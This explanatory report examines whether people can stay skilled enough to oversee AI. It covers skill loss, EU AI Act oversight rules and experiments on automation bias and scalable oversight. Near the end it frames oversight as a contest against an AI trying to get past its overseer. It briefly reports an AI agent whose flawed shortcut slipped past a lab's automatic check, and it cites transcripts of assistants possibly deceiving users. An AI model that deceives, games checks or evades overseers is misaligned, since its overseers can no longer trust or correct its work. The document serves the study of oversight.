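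*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent can produce plans, messages and code faster than anyone can read them. It may also ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, they get less practice at looking for evidence and thinking a problem through. The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers commonly use human feedback to train AI systems, so if people carelessly approve bad work, later systems could learn to produce more of it.

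The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, published in July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none. She may eventually lose her feel for strategic omissions in a contract. The article concludes that better AI can make oversight weaker, because people hand over more of the work and so get less practice.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than either publication suggests. The studies of colonoscopy and of airline pilots had mixed results. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI for their own work, not professional overseers followed over several years. The World Economic Forum article asserts that in many cases today people could not do the job without AI, but gives no count of them. A better AI system also makes fewer mistakes, so people who have lost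 some skill may still let fewer errors through overall.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. They define verification capacity as people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker they usually rely on. It changes over time according to a simple rule:

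Future capacity = the current capacity that survives + the practice and training that have newly taken effect

A company might have staff review changes to its software with the help of an automated checker. Skilled staff catch some errors that the checker misses, but keeping them skilled is expensive because they have to do some work by hand that AI could do faster. The company would therefore weigh the cost of practice against the harm from the errors it prevents.

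In the model, a better checker makes extra human skill less valuable while the checker works. Better reviewers are worth paying for if the checker misses 40 of every 100 errors, but they hardly seem worth the money if it misses only one. The company therefore cuts back on practice, and its staff are less skilled when the checker eventually stops working.

Gan and Gan calculated what would happen with three checkers of different quality:

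| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from the model, not from any real company, and depend on assumed values for how fast skill fades, how much practice costs and how often the checker fails. With the strongest checker, the staff have lost so much skill that they are not much better than people with no training in the task, who would catch about 13% of errors. The gap then narrows because the company starts rebuilding skill at once.

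The company in the model knowingly lets its staff lose skill, even though it pays for all the harm its errors cause. It does so because, over a long period that includes checker failures, it misses only 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. But it misses 41.3% of errors when the strongest checker is out of action, and 23.0% when the weakest is.

Which of these numbers matters more depends on how much harm an error can do. The average matters more for spelling mistakes on a website, but for an AI system that could do serious harm, a short period of very weak checking may be unacceptable. Gan and Gan point out that a strategic attacker would act just after the checker fails, when the staff miss 78.5% of errors.

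Companies also don't always bear the harm they cause. When an AI hiring system wrongly rejects a good candidate, the candidate bears most of the loss. If the company with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps so little skill that its staff catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if the company bears all the harm.

In the model, preventing the worst outcomes is affordable. If a regulator requires the company to keep enough skill to catch at least half of errors whenever the checker fails, the company's costs rise by about 15% with the strongest checker and not at all with the other two. The company can also tell its staff to be more suspicious during a failure. If they wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% with the skill they already have. This would slow work down, but a company might tolerate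 that for a few days.

The result depends on the assumption that people and the checker can do much the same job. Some tools instead make expert judgement more valuable, for instance by raising questions that only an expert can answer. Exercises might also replace the practice that people lose. Gan and Gan acknowledge that no existing study isolates the process they describe. They propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order, then testing how well each team does without it. The model gives employers a good reason to test their staff without AI, but it isn't evidence that the staff have lost skill.

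Employers can test staff with planted errors, but this takes many cases. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could distinguish a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90%. It would be too imprecise to detect the skill lost over a single period in the model, so an employer who wants early warning would need more cases, longer intervals or results from many people.

### Why retraining can come too late

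An employer might reasonably plan to retrain people if they turn out to need the skill. The trouble is that training takes time to have any effect. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a team that needs a capability of 1 to meet its target for catching errors. The team loses 10% of its capability each period, and training that starts when the checker fails makes no difference until four periods later. The team therefore has to cope with the current period and the next three using the skill it already has:

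| Capability at the start | When the checker fails | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

A team that starts with exactly what it needs falls short after one period. To still have enough when the training takes effect, it has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 times the target. The reserve it needs grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods, the team would have to start with 1 ÷ 0.9⁷, or about 2.09 times the target.

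The rates are hypothetical. A real team might need a smaller reserve if some trainees are about to qualify, if checking by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if outside experts are available at short notice. If the company can safely suspend the service until the checker works again, it may need no reserve.

The same reasoning applies to a whole profession, where the delay is much longer. If a country discovers in 2040 that it has too few people who can check AI-written code without help, and training new ones takes six years, it will not have more until 2046. Whether there are enough skilled overseers in the 2040s will therefore depend largely on whom employers and universities train in the 2030s, before anyone can be sure how many the country will need.

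### Rules that make people practise

Regulations in some industries require workers to keep practising. A nuclear reactor operator in the United States must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. All licensed operators also take an annual operating test and practise responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot may fly passengers only after making at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

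The reactor rules are the better model for AI oversight because they require a test as well as recent practice. A test is needed to show whether operators have stayed skilled, since hours on the job show only that they had the chance. The annual exercises also cover emergencies, which operators may never meet in ordinary work. AI overseers may likewise rarely see the failures that matter most.

Encouraging practice without requiring it can easily fall short, as it did in aviation. In January 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. Three years later, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual flying, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by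 hand. The FAA therefore could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to AI. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular tests without it, and work under supervision for a while if they fell below the standard. The World Economic Forum article calls for making structured practice without AI a duty of institutions rather than leaving it to individual workers. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate overseers before their attention fails and to protect their knowledge of the subject.

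These are sensible proposals, but they would be harder to enforce than the rules for reactors. Reactor operators are a small, licensed group, and their equipment changes slowly enough for regulators to specify the emergencies they must practise. Most people who review AI-written code need no licence, and the AI they supervise may change several times a year. Employers bought the AI to save time, so they have little reason to pay people to work without it unless a regulator, insurer or customer requires it.

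### Where will experienced overseers come from?

Rules that require practice help people keep a skill, but they have to acquire it first. Senior programmers became good at spotting bad code partly by writing and fixing simple code as juniors, work that AI now does well. If employers hire fewer juniors, they may have fewer experienced reviewers ten years later.

There is some evidence that AI has begun to reduce junior employment. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from the largest American payroll company. They found that since the spread of generative AI, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to it, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Another 2025 study, by Seyed Hosseini and Guy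 Lichtinger of Harvard, found that junior employment fell at American firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not. The decline came mostly from reduced hiring, not from more dismissals.

Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Interest rates rose and the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom ended around the time ChatGPT appeared, and both would have badly hurt young programmers' job prospects. The Stanford study adjusted for shocks that affected whole firms, but firms may have cut back on junior programmers in particular for reasons unrelated to AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Their study covers only about the first two years of chatbot use, so it can't rule out later effects from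 more capable AI agents.

The cause matters for oversight mainly because it affects whether hiring will recover. If high interest rates caused the drop, employers may hire juniors again when rates fall. If AI has made junior work unprofitable, the main reason to hire beginners will be to train future reviewers. Each employer would rather its competitors paid for this training, since a programmer it has spent years training can leave for another company.

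Scientific peer review offers a small example of how the supply of experienced judges can lag behind the amount of work to be judged. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large AI research conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the year the organisers began requiring authors to help with reviewing. But the requirement did not cover area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number grew by only 31.9%, so each had about 14 papers to handle, up from 12. It was easier to find more reviewers than more people to judge their reviews. Employers could face the same shortage if AI lets them produce far more work with the same number of senior staff.

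### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to make institutions provide competent overseers. The EU amended it in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Three of its articles now deal with what overseers know and can do:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Companies that develop or use AI systems | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with them | In its amended form, 27 July 2026 |
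| 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Design systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus weakened Article 4. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that companies previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now only have to support its development, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*, the Commission had said that regulators would begin enforcing the duty on 3 August 2026, a week after the weaker version took effect.

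The EU had a reasonable case for the change. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and placed an extra burden on small ones. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements has little need to prove that its staff understand AI. But Article 4 also covers the many office workers who rely on AI without being appointed as overseers, and no other article requires employers to improve these workers' ability to judge it.

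Professional overseers of high-risk systems are better protected, because the Omnibus delayed Articles 14 and 26 without weakening them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The strictest rule requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for the police and border authorities.

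Article 26 is the most important of the three for the supply of skilled overseers, but it doesn't define "necessary competence". Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. For example, from December 2027 the hiring manager's employer will have to give her the training and authority to oversee the video interview system. If she then accepts the system's scores for three years and loses her own sense of what a good answer sounds like, the article doesn't require anyone to test whether she could still catch a bad score.

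Technical standards could fill this gap, but they are late. The preamble to the Omnibus gives their delay as one reason for amending the Act. Laux said in the podcast that the International Organization for Standardization was also writing a standard on human oversight and was not close to finishing it. He said such standards could go in two directions. Under one, a company could give its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and tick a box to record that it had instructed her. Under the other, it would test whether she used the instructions as intended. As a researcher, he would prefer testing, but he admits it is slow and expensive.

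Laux noted that people tend to trust an AI system more when they know a human is overseeing it. If the standards require only checklists, the public may come to trust systems whose overseers cannot catch their mistakes. Gaube and colleagues add that it is hard to turn the legal requirements into testable criteria, so even a well-meaning regulator may end up checking only whether overseers have training certificates.

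### Auditing is not yet a profession

Auditors could check whether overseers are competent, but nobody has settled what makes an auditor competent. Accountants who audit large companies need a recognised qualification, and a professional body can expel them for bad work. AI auditing mostly lacks both. New York City's rule on hiring tools requires bias auditors to be independent and impartial, but not to hold a professional qualification. That may be enough for calculating selection rates, but not for auditing the developer of a leading AI model.

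The British government plans to create such a profession. In September 2025 it published a roadmap for "third-party AI assurance", its term for independent checks on AI systems. It found that assurance firms struggled to recruit people with the right mix of technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and that customers had no reliable way to tell good firms from bad ones. It planned to bring together experts and organisations to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, as steps towards certifying or registering them.

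Starting with skills makes sense, because certification is of little use until people agree on what to test. But a voluntary code will not stop unqualified people from selling audits. Because AI systems keep changing, certified auditors would also have to retake the exam regularly, much as reactor operators do.

The EU has a similar shortage of institutions. Under the AI Act, an outside body must assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, member states have been slow to set up the arrangements for these assessments. The World Economic Forum article says that the EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. Hiring from these companies brings in people who understand the latest systems, but it also makes the supply of public overseers depend on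 how many experts the companies train and how many are willing to leave.

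## How well do people catch AI errors, alone and with AI help?

Training and certificates are of little use if people can't catch AI errors. Researchers have tested whether they can, with participants ranging from radiologists and army cadets to people recruited online. Some have also tested whether AI can help people check work they couldn't check alone. If it can, future overseers may need less expertise than today's.

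Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may raise the rent, and it says yes. To check the answer alone, she would have to read a forty-page lease. An AI system could quote the relevant clause, so she only has to read one paragraph. It could split the question into parts, such as whether the clause applies this year and whether the landlord gave enough notice. Or a second AI could argue that the answer is wrong, and she could judge which argument is better. Each kind of help leaves her with an easier question than the original. But it only works if she can answer that easier question and doesn't simply accept whatever the AI shows her.

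### A test on nearly 1,900 questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compiled 1,886 items from nine existing collections. For some items, people had to find facts or answer questions about a long text. For others, they answered hard science questions, or read transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. More than 420 people recruited online took part. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

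On the 952 items in the main comparison, the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer was right 68.9% of the time. The researchers then combined the two, using each side's confidence to decide whose answer to accept. The best combination was right 69.3% of the time, or about four more correct answers than the model alone, a difference that could easily be luck.

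Even a perfect way of choosing between people's answers and the model's would have added only about nine points to the model's accuracy, because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of items. The model's confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so it was a poor guide to when a person's help was needed, and on the deception transcripts it was no better than chance.

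Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the items the model was least sure about. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, the share of individual answers that were right rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model had got right. On the items it had got wrong, where an overseer is needed, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People also tended to settle on the first of the two answers even when the second was correct. So the help mainly led people to agree with the model when it was right.

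Splitting questions into parts had more uneven results. The model divided each item into about nine smaller questions, and people answered those it had low confidence in. This helped with long texts but produced wrong answers on all 17 deception items. On those items, the model's questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. If an AI system chooses the questions, someone still has to notice when it leaves out an important one.

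The participants were not specialists, and specialists might have caught more of the model's mistakes in science. GPT-5-mini was far from the strongest model available by late 2026. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but ordinary people might be able to correct fewer of them.

Specialists do not always work well with AI either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. These doctors seem to have had the opposite problem from Xu and colleagues' participants, since they gained little from a model that usually did better than they did. The trial measured diagnosis, though, not how well doctors catch an AI system's mistakes.

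### Research can make people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether more time and web access help people catch AI errors, in one of two experiments on scalable oversight in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

In the other experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned an AI model that they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time.

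Half of these people had also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but this group did better than the others when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. It is still one of the more hopeful results for oversight, because people most need help when the model is wrong.

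In the web experiment, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 similar questions. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and half also got an AI-written list of points to check. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

This may have happened because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. Someone who looks up three legal rules in an answer and finds them all correct may trust its conclusion, even though the answer applies one of them wrongly. The short lessons in lateral reading taught students to check whether a source is credible, but a mistake in reasoning is harder to find that way.

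Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than nearly all of the 106. The group is too small to show that seeing GPT-4's answers lowered anyone's score, but the range of scores suggests that how well people research matters a lot.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more optimistic 2022 study, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy is sensible but depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, and newer models know more.

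### Where AI help worked

Law students did much better with AI help in a study of default judgments, which courts can issue when a person who has been sued does not respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments over debts, and its attorneys have about four minutes for each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

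The researchers built an assistant that says whether a case meets each legal requirement and quotes the evidence from the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then gave a random half of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The table shows how often reviewers were right on five of the seven requirements:

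| What the reviewer had to check | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last payment was recent enough to sue | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| The evidence supports the balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| The evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| The evidence shows who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| The request does not exceed the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

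The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that students without it would have avoided. They did slightly better with the assistant than it did alone on six of the seven requirements. These differences may be due to chance, but the students at least did not lower the assistant's accuracy, unlike the people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment.

The task suited AI help unusually well. A case file had about 55 pages, and many of the requirements depended on a single date, address or amount, which is slow to find but quick to check once someone points it out. The software also discarded any quotation it could not find in the file. Lawyers had already turned the law into a checklist, so neither the students nor the AI had to work out which questions to ask.

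The assistant helped less with requirements where finding the evidence was not the main difficulty. For example, establishing who owns a debt may require reasoning through a series of sales, and students caught three of the six faulty cases of this kind both with and without the assistant. Much of the overall gain also came from students rejecting fewer sound cases rather than catching more faulty ones. The clearest exception was requests that exceeded the original claim, where students caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it.

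The participants were new to this work, so the study can't show whether experienced court staff would gain as much. The participants also had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as the court's attorneys get.

### Experts who noticed errors but rarely changed their minds

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on a five-point scale for qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They rated the videos alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The raters knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

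The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught bigger errors more often, noticing 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

But they seldom changed their ratings, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. This was partly good, because an expert who has already given a sound rating should keep it when the AI is wrong. But it also meant they made little use of good advice. In real oversight, where an AI system's score may take effect unless someone changes it, noticing an error without acting would not be enough.

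The AI also caught an error that all 12 experts had missed. A biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The experts specialized in teaching, and one admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge.

### From flight simulators to mammograms

Automation bias long predates modern AI. In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with an automated aid missed problems it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it. *Black Box Warning* quotes their explanation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. It also cites a medical study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and one in ten of the patients got unnecessary treatment.

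People are more likely to defer to AI when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The court assistant's quotations may have been so useful because they made checking almost as easy as agreeing.

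Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
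| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, though even they were wrong more often than right. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would therefore wrongly conclude that experience hardly matters. The study probably overstates the danger in practice, because few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often.

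Other medical studies also suggest that experience helps. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then at least two weeks later with AI. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after wrong AI advice. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. It also says that AI explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

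These studies compared people who already differed in experience, so they can't prove that experience caused the difference in results. But that explanation is plausible, because a radiologist who can read the scan herself has a reason to reject a wrong suggestion from the AI, while a beginner may not.

### Trained and untrained young people

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) makes the comparison closest to the debate about digital natives. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task earlier. Both groups were young and about the same age, and everyone compared had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst,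 and could change their answer.

The cadets changed their answers after 14% of the recommendations, and the public after 23%. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that their training may be the reason.

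Kahn and colleagues call the cadets "AI natives", but the young members of the public were born at about the same time, so the gap between the groups can't be due to their generation. It may not be due to training in AI either. The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, so they had better reasons to trust their own judgement. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and people knew more about AI by then. An experiment that trained a random half of the cadets would be a much better test of the effect of training.

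### How ordinary users say they check

Most people who rely on AI have no such training and decide for themselves whether to check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Seventy per cent said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave usable answers to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

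A quarter said they compared the output with other sources, such as websites or a search engine. Others may do this without mentioning it, since the question did not offer a list of methods. People gave good reasons for checking, such as having caught the AI in a mistake before or being responsible for the result at work. Some who did not check said they used AI only for unimportant things, which is also reasonable. Others said that checking would defeat the purpose of a time-saving tool, or that they had stopped checking once they trusted it.

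That last habit, though understandable, leaves people exposed to rare mistakes. The 11% who said they check only when something looks wrong are exposed too. Kelley and colleagues point out that such people may miss errors that are hard to spot.

The survey doesn't measure how well people check AI answers, or even whether they check as often as they say. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers spent about 20 minutes at a time comparing AI answers with other sources, far longer than most users would, and still became more confident in wrong answers.

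### What AI help can replace

AI help seems to work best when it saves people from searching. The law students did not need to read 55 pages for a payment date, because the assistant found it and they could see at once whether the quotation matched. A reviewer with brief training and a good checklist may be able to do such work well. Better tools could therefore let more people oversee AI in tasks where the evidence is easy to recognise.

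AI help is a much poorer substitute for knowing what good work looks like. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps, and they recognised it as a mistake because they knew how to do the analysis.

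Reading every step is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five AI agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling more than 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Experts can save time by knowing where to look. The lead researcher in the fly laboratory checked another analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, an earlier step in the analysis went wrong.

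An AI system could easily draw that plot, but the overseer has to know how a fly walks to interpret it. She also has to keep practicing that knowledge while AI does the routine work. Growing up with AI might teach her to ask for the plot, but she would still have to learn the biology.

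## Can human skill keep pace with AI?

It takes years to learn enough biology to catch a faulty analysis of fruit flies, while AI systems improve in months. A child born in 2026 will finish a university degree in about 2048. If she trains as a radiologist in the United States, she will spend four years in medical school and about five more in hospital training, and start work in about 2057. Her generation's ability to oversee AI therefore has to be judged against the AI systems of the 2050s.

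Adults can learn faster than this suggests. Employers can retrain the people they have, and students became better at judging websites after six hours of lessons in lateral reading. But a field like radiology takes far longer to learn, and the hardest part of oversight usually depends on knowing the subject.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

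In January 2026, the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, the longest time horizon was about 12 hours, reached by a model released two and a half months after the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

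METR added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If that continued while a student completed a four-year degree, the time horizon would grow 10,000-fold, from a week to about two centuries of full-time work. Extrapolating that far ahead is unreliable, but even if growth slowed to one doubling a year, AI systems would be able to do tasks 16 times as long by the time the student graduated.

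There are good reasons not to take the figures literally. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most real work, and AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and found that those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. Some of the earlier progress was therefore easier than it looked. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so this does not account for the recent gains.

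The speed of the trend is more certain than the exact time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling the uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each case, but a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction.

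Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI is improving more slowly at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes for their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Overseers in ordinary workplaces may therefore have more time to adapt than METR's chart implies.

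The pace also depends on what researchers measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was on average 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

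Even the slower rate is very fast compared with human education. AI can also catch up quickly in abilities that people take for granted. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, an ability Prensky credited to young gamers. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

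AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR assessed how much this was happening at Anthropic in October 2026, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its conclusions. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to METR, capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so outsiders can't check the conclusion. This is a common problem in auditing leading AI companies.

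### A model of the capability gap

A growing capability gap matters only as far as it makes oversight fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI system that tries to get past it. They gave each player an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win:

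Chance that the overseer succeeds = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

The overseer succeeds half the time if the ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time if the AI is 400 points ahead.

Here is an illustrative example with invented ratings. An overseer starts 100 points ahead of the AI. She gains 10 points a year from experience and better training, while successive AI systems gain 100:

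| Year | Overseer's lead | Chance that she succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64% |
| 1 | 10 | 51% |
| 2 | −80 | 39% |
| 3 | −170 | 27% |
| 4 | −260 | 18% |
| 5 | −350 | 12% |

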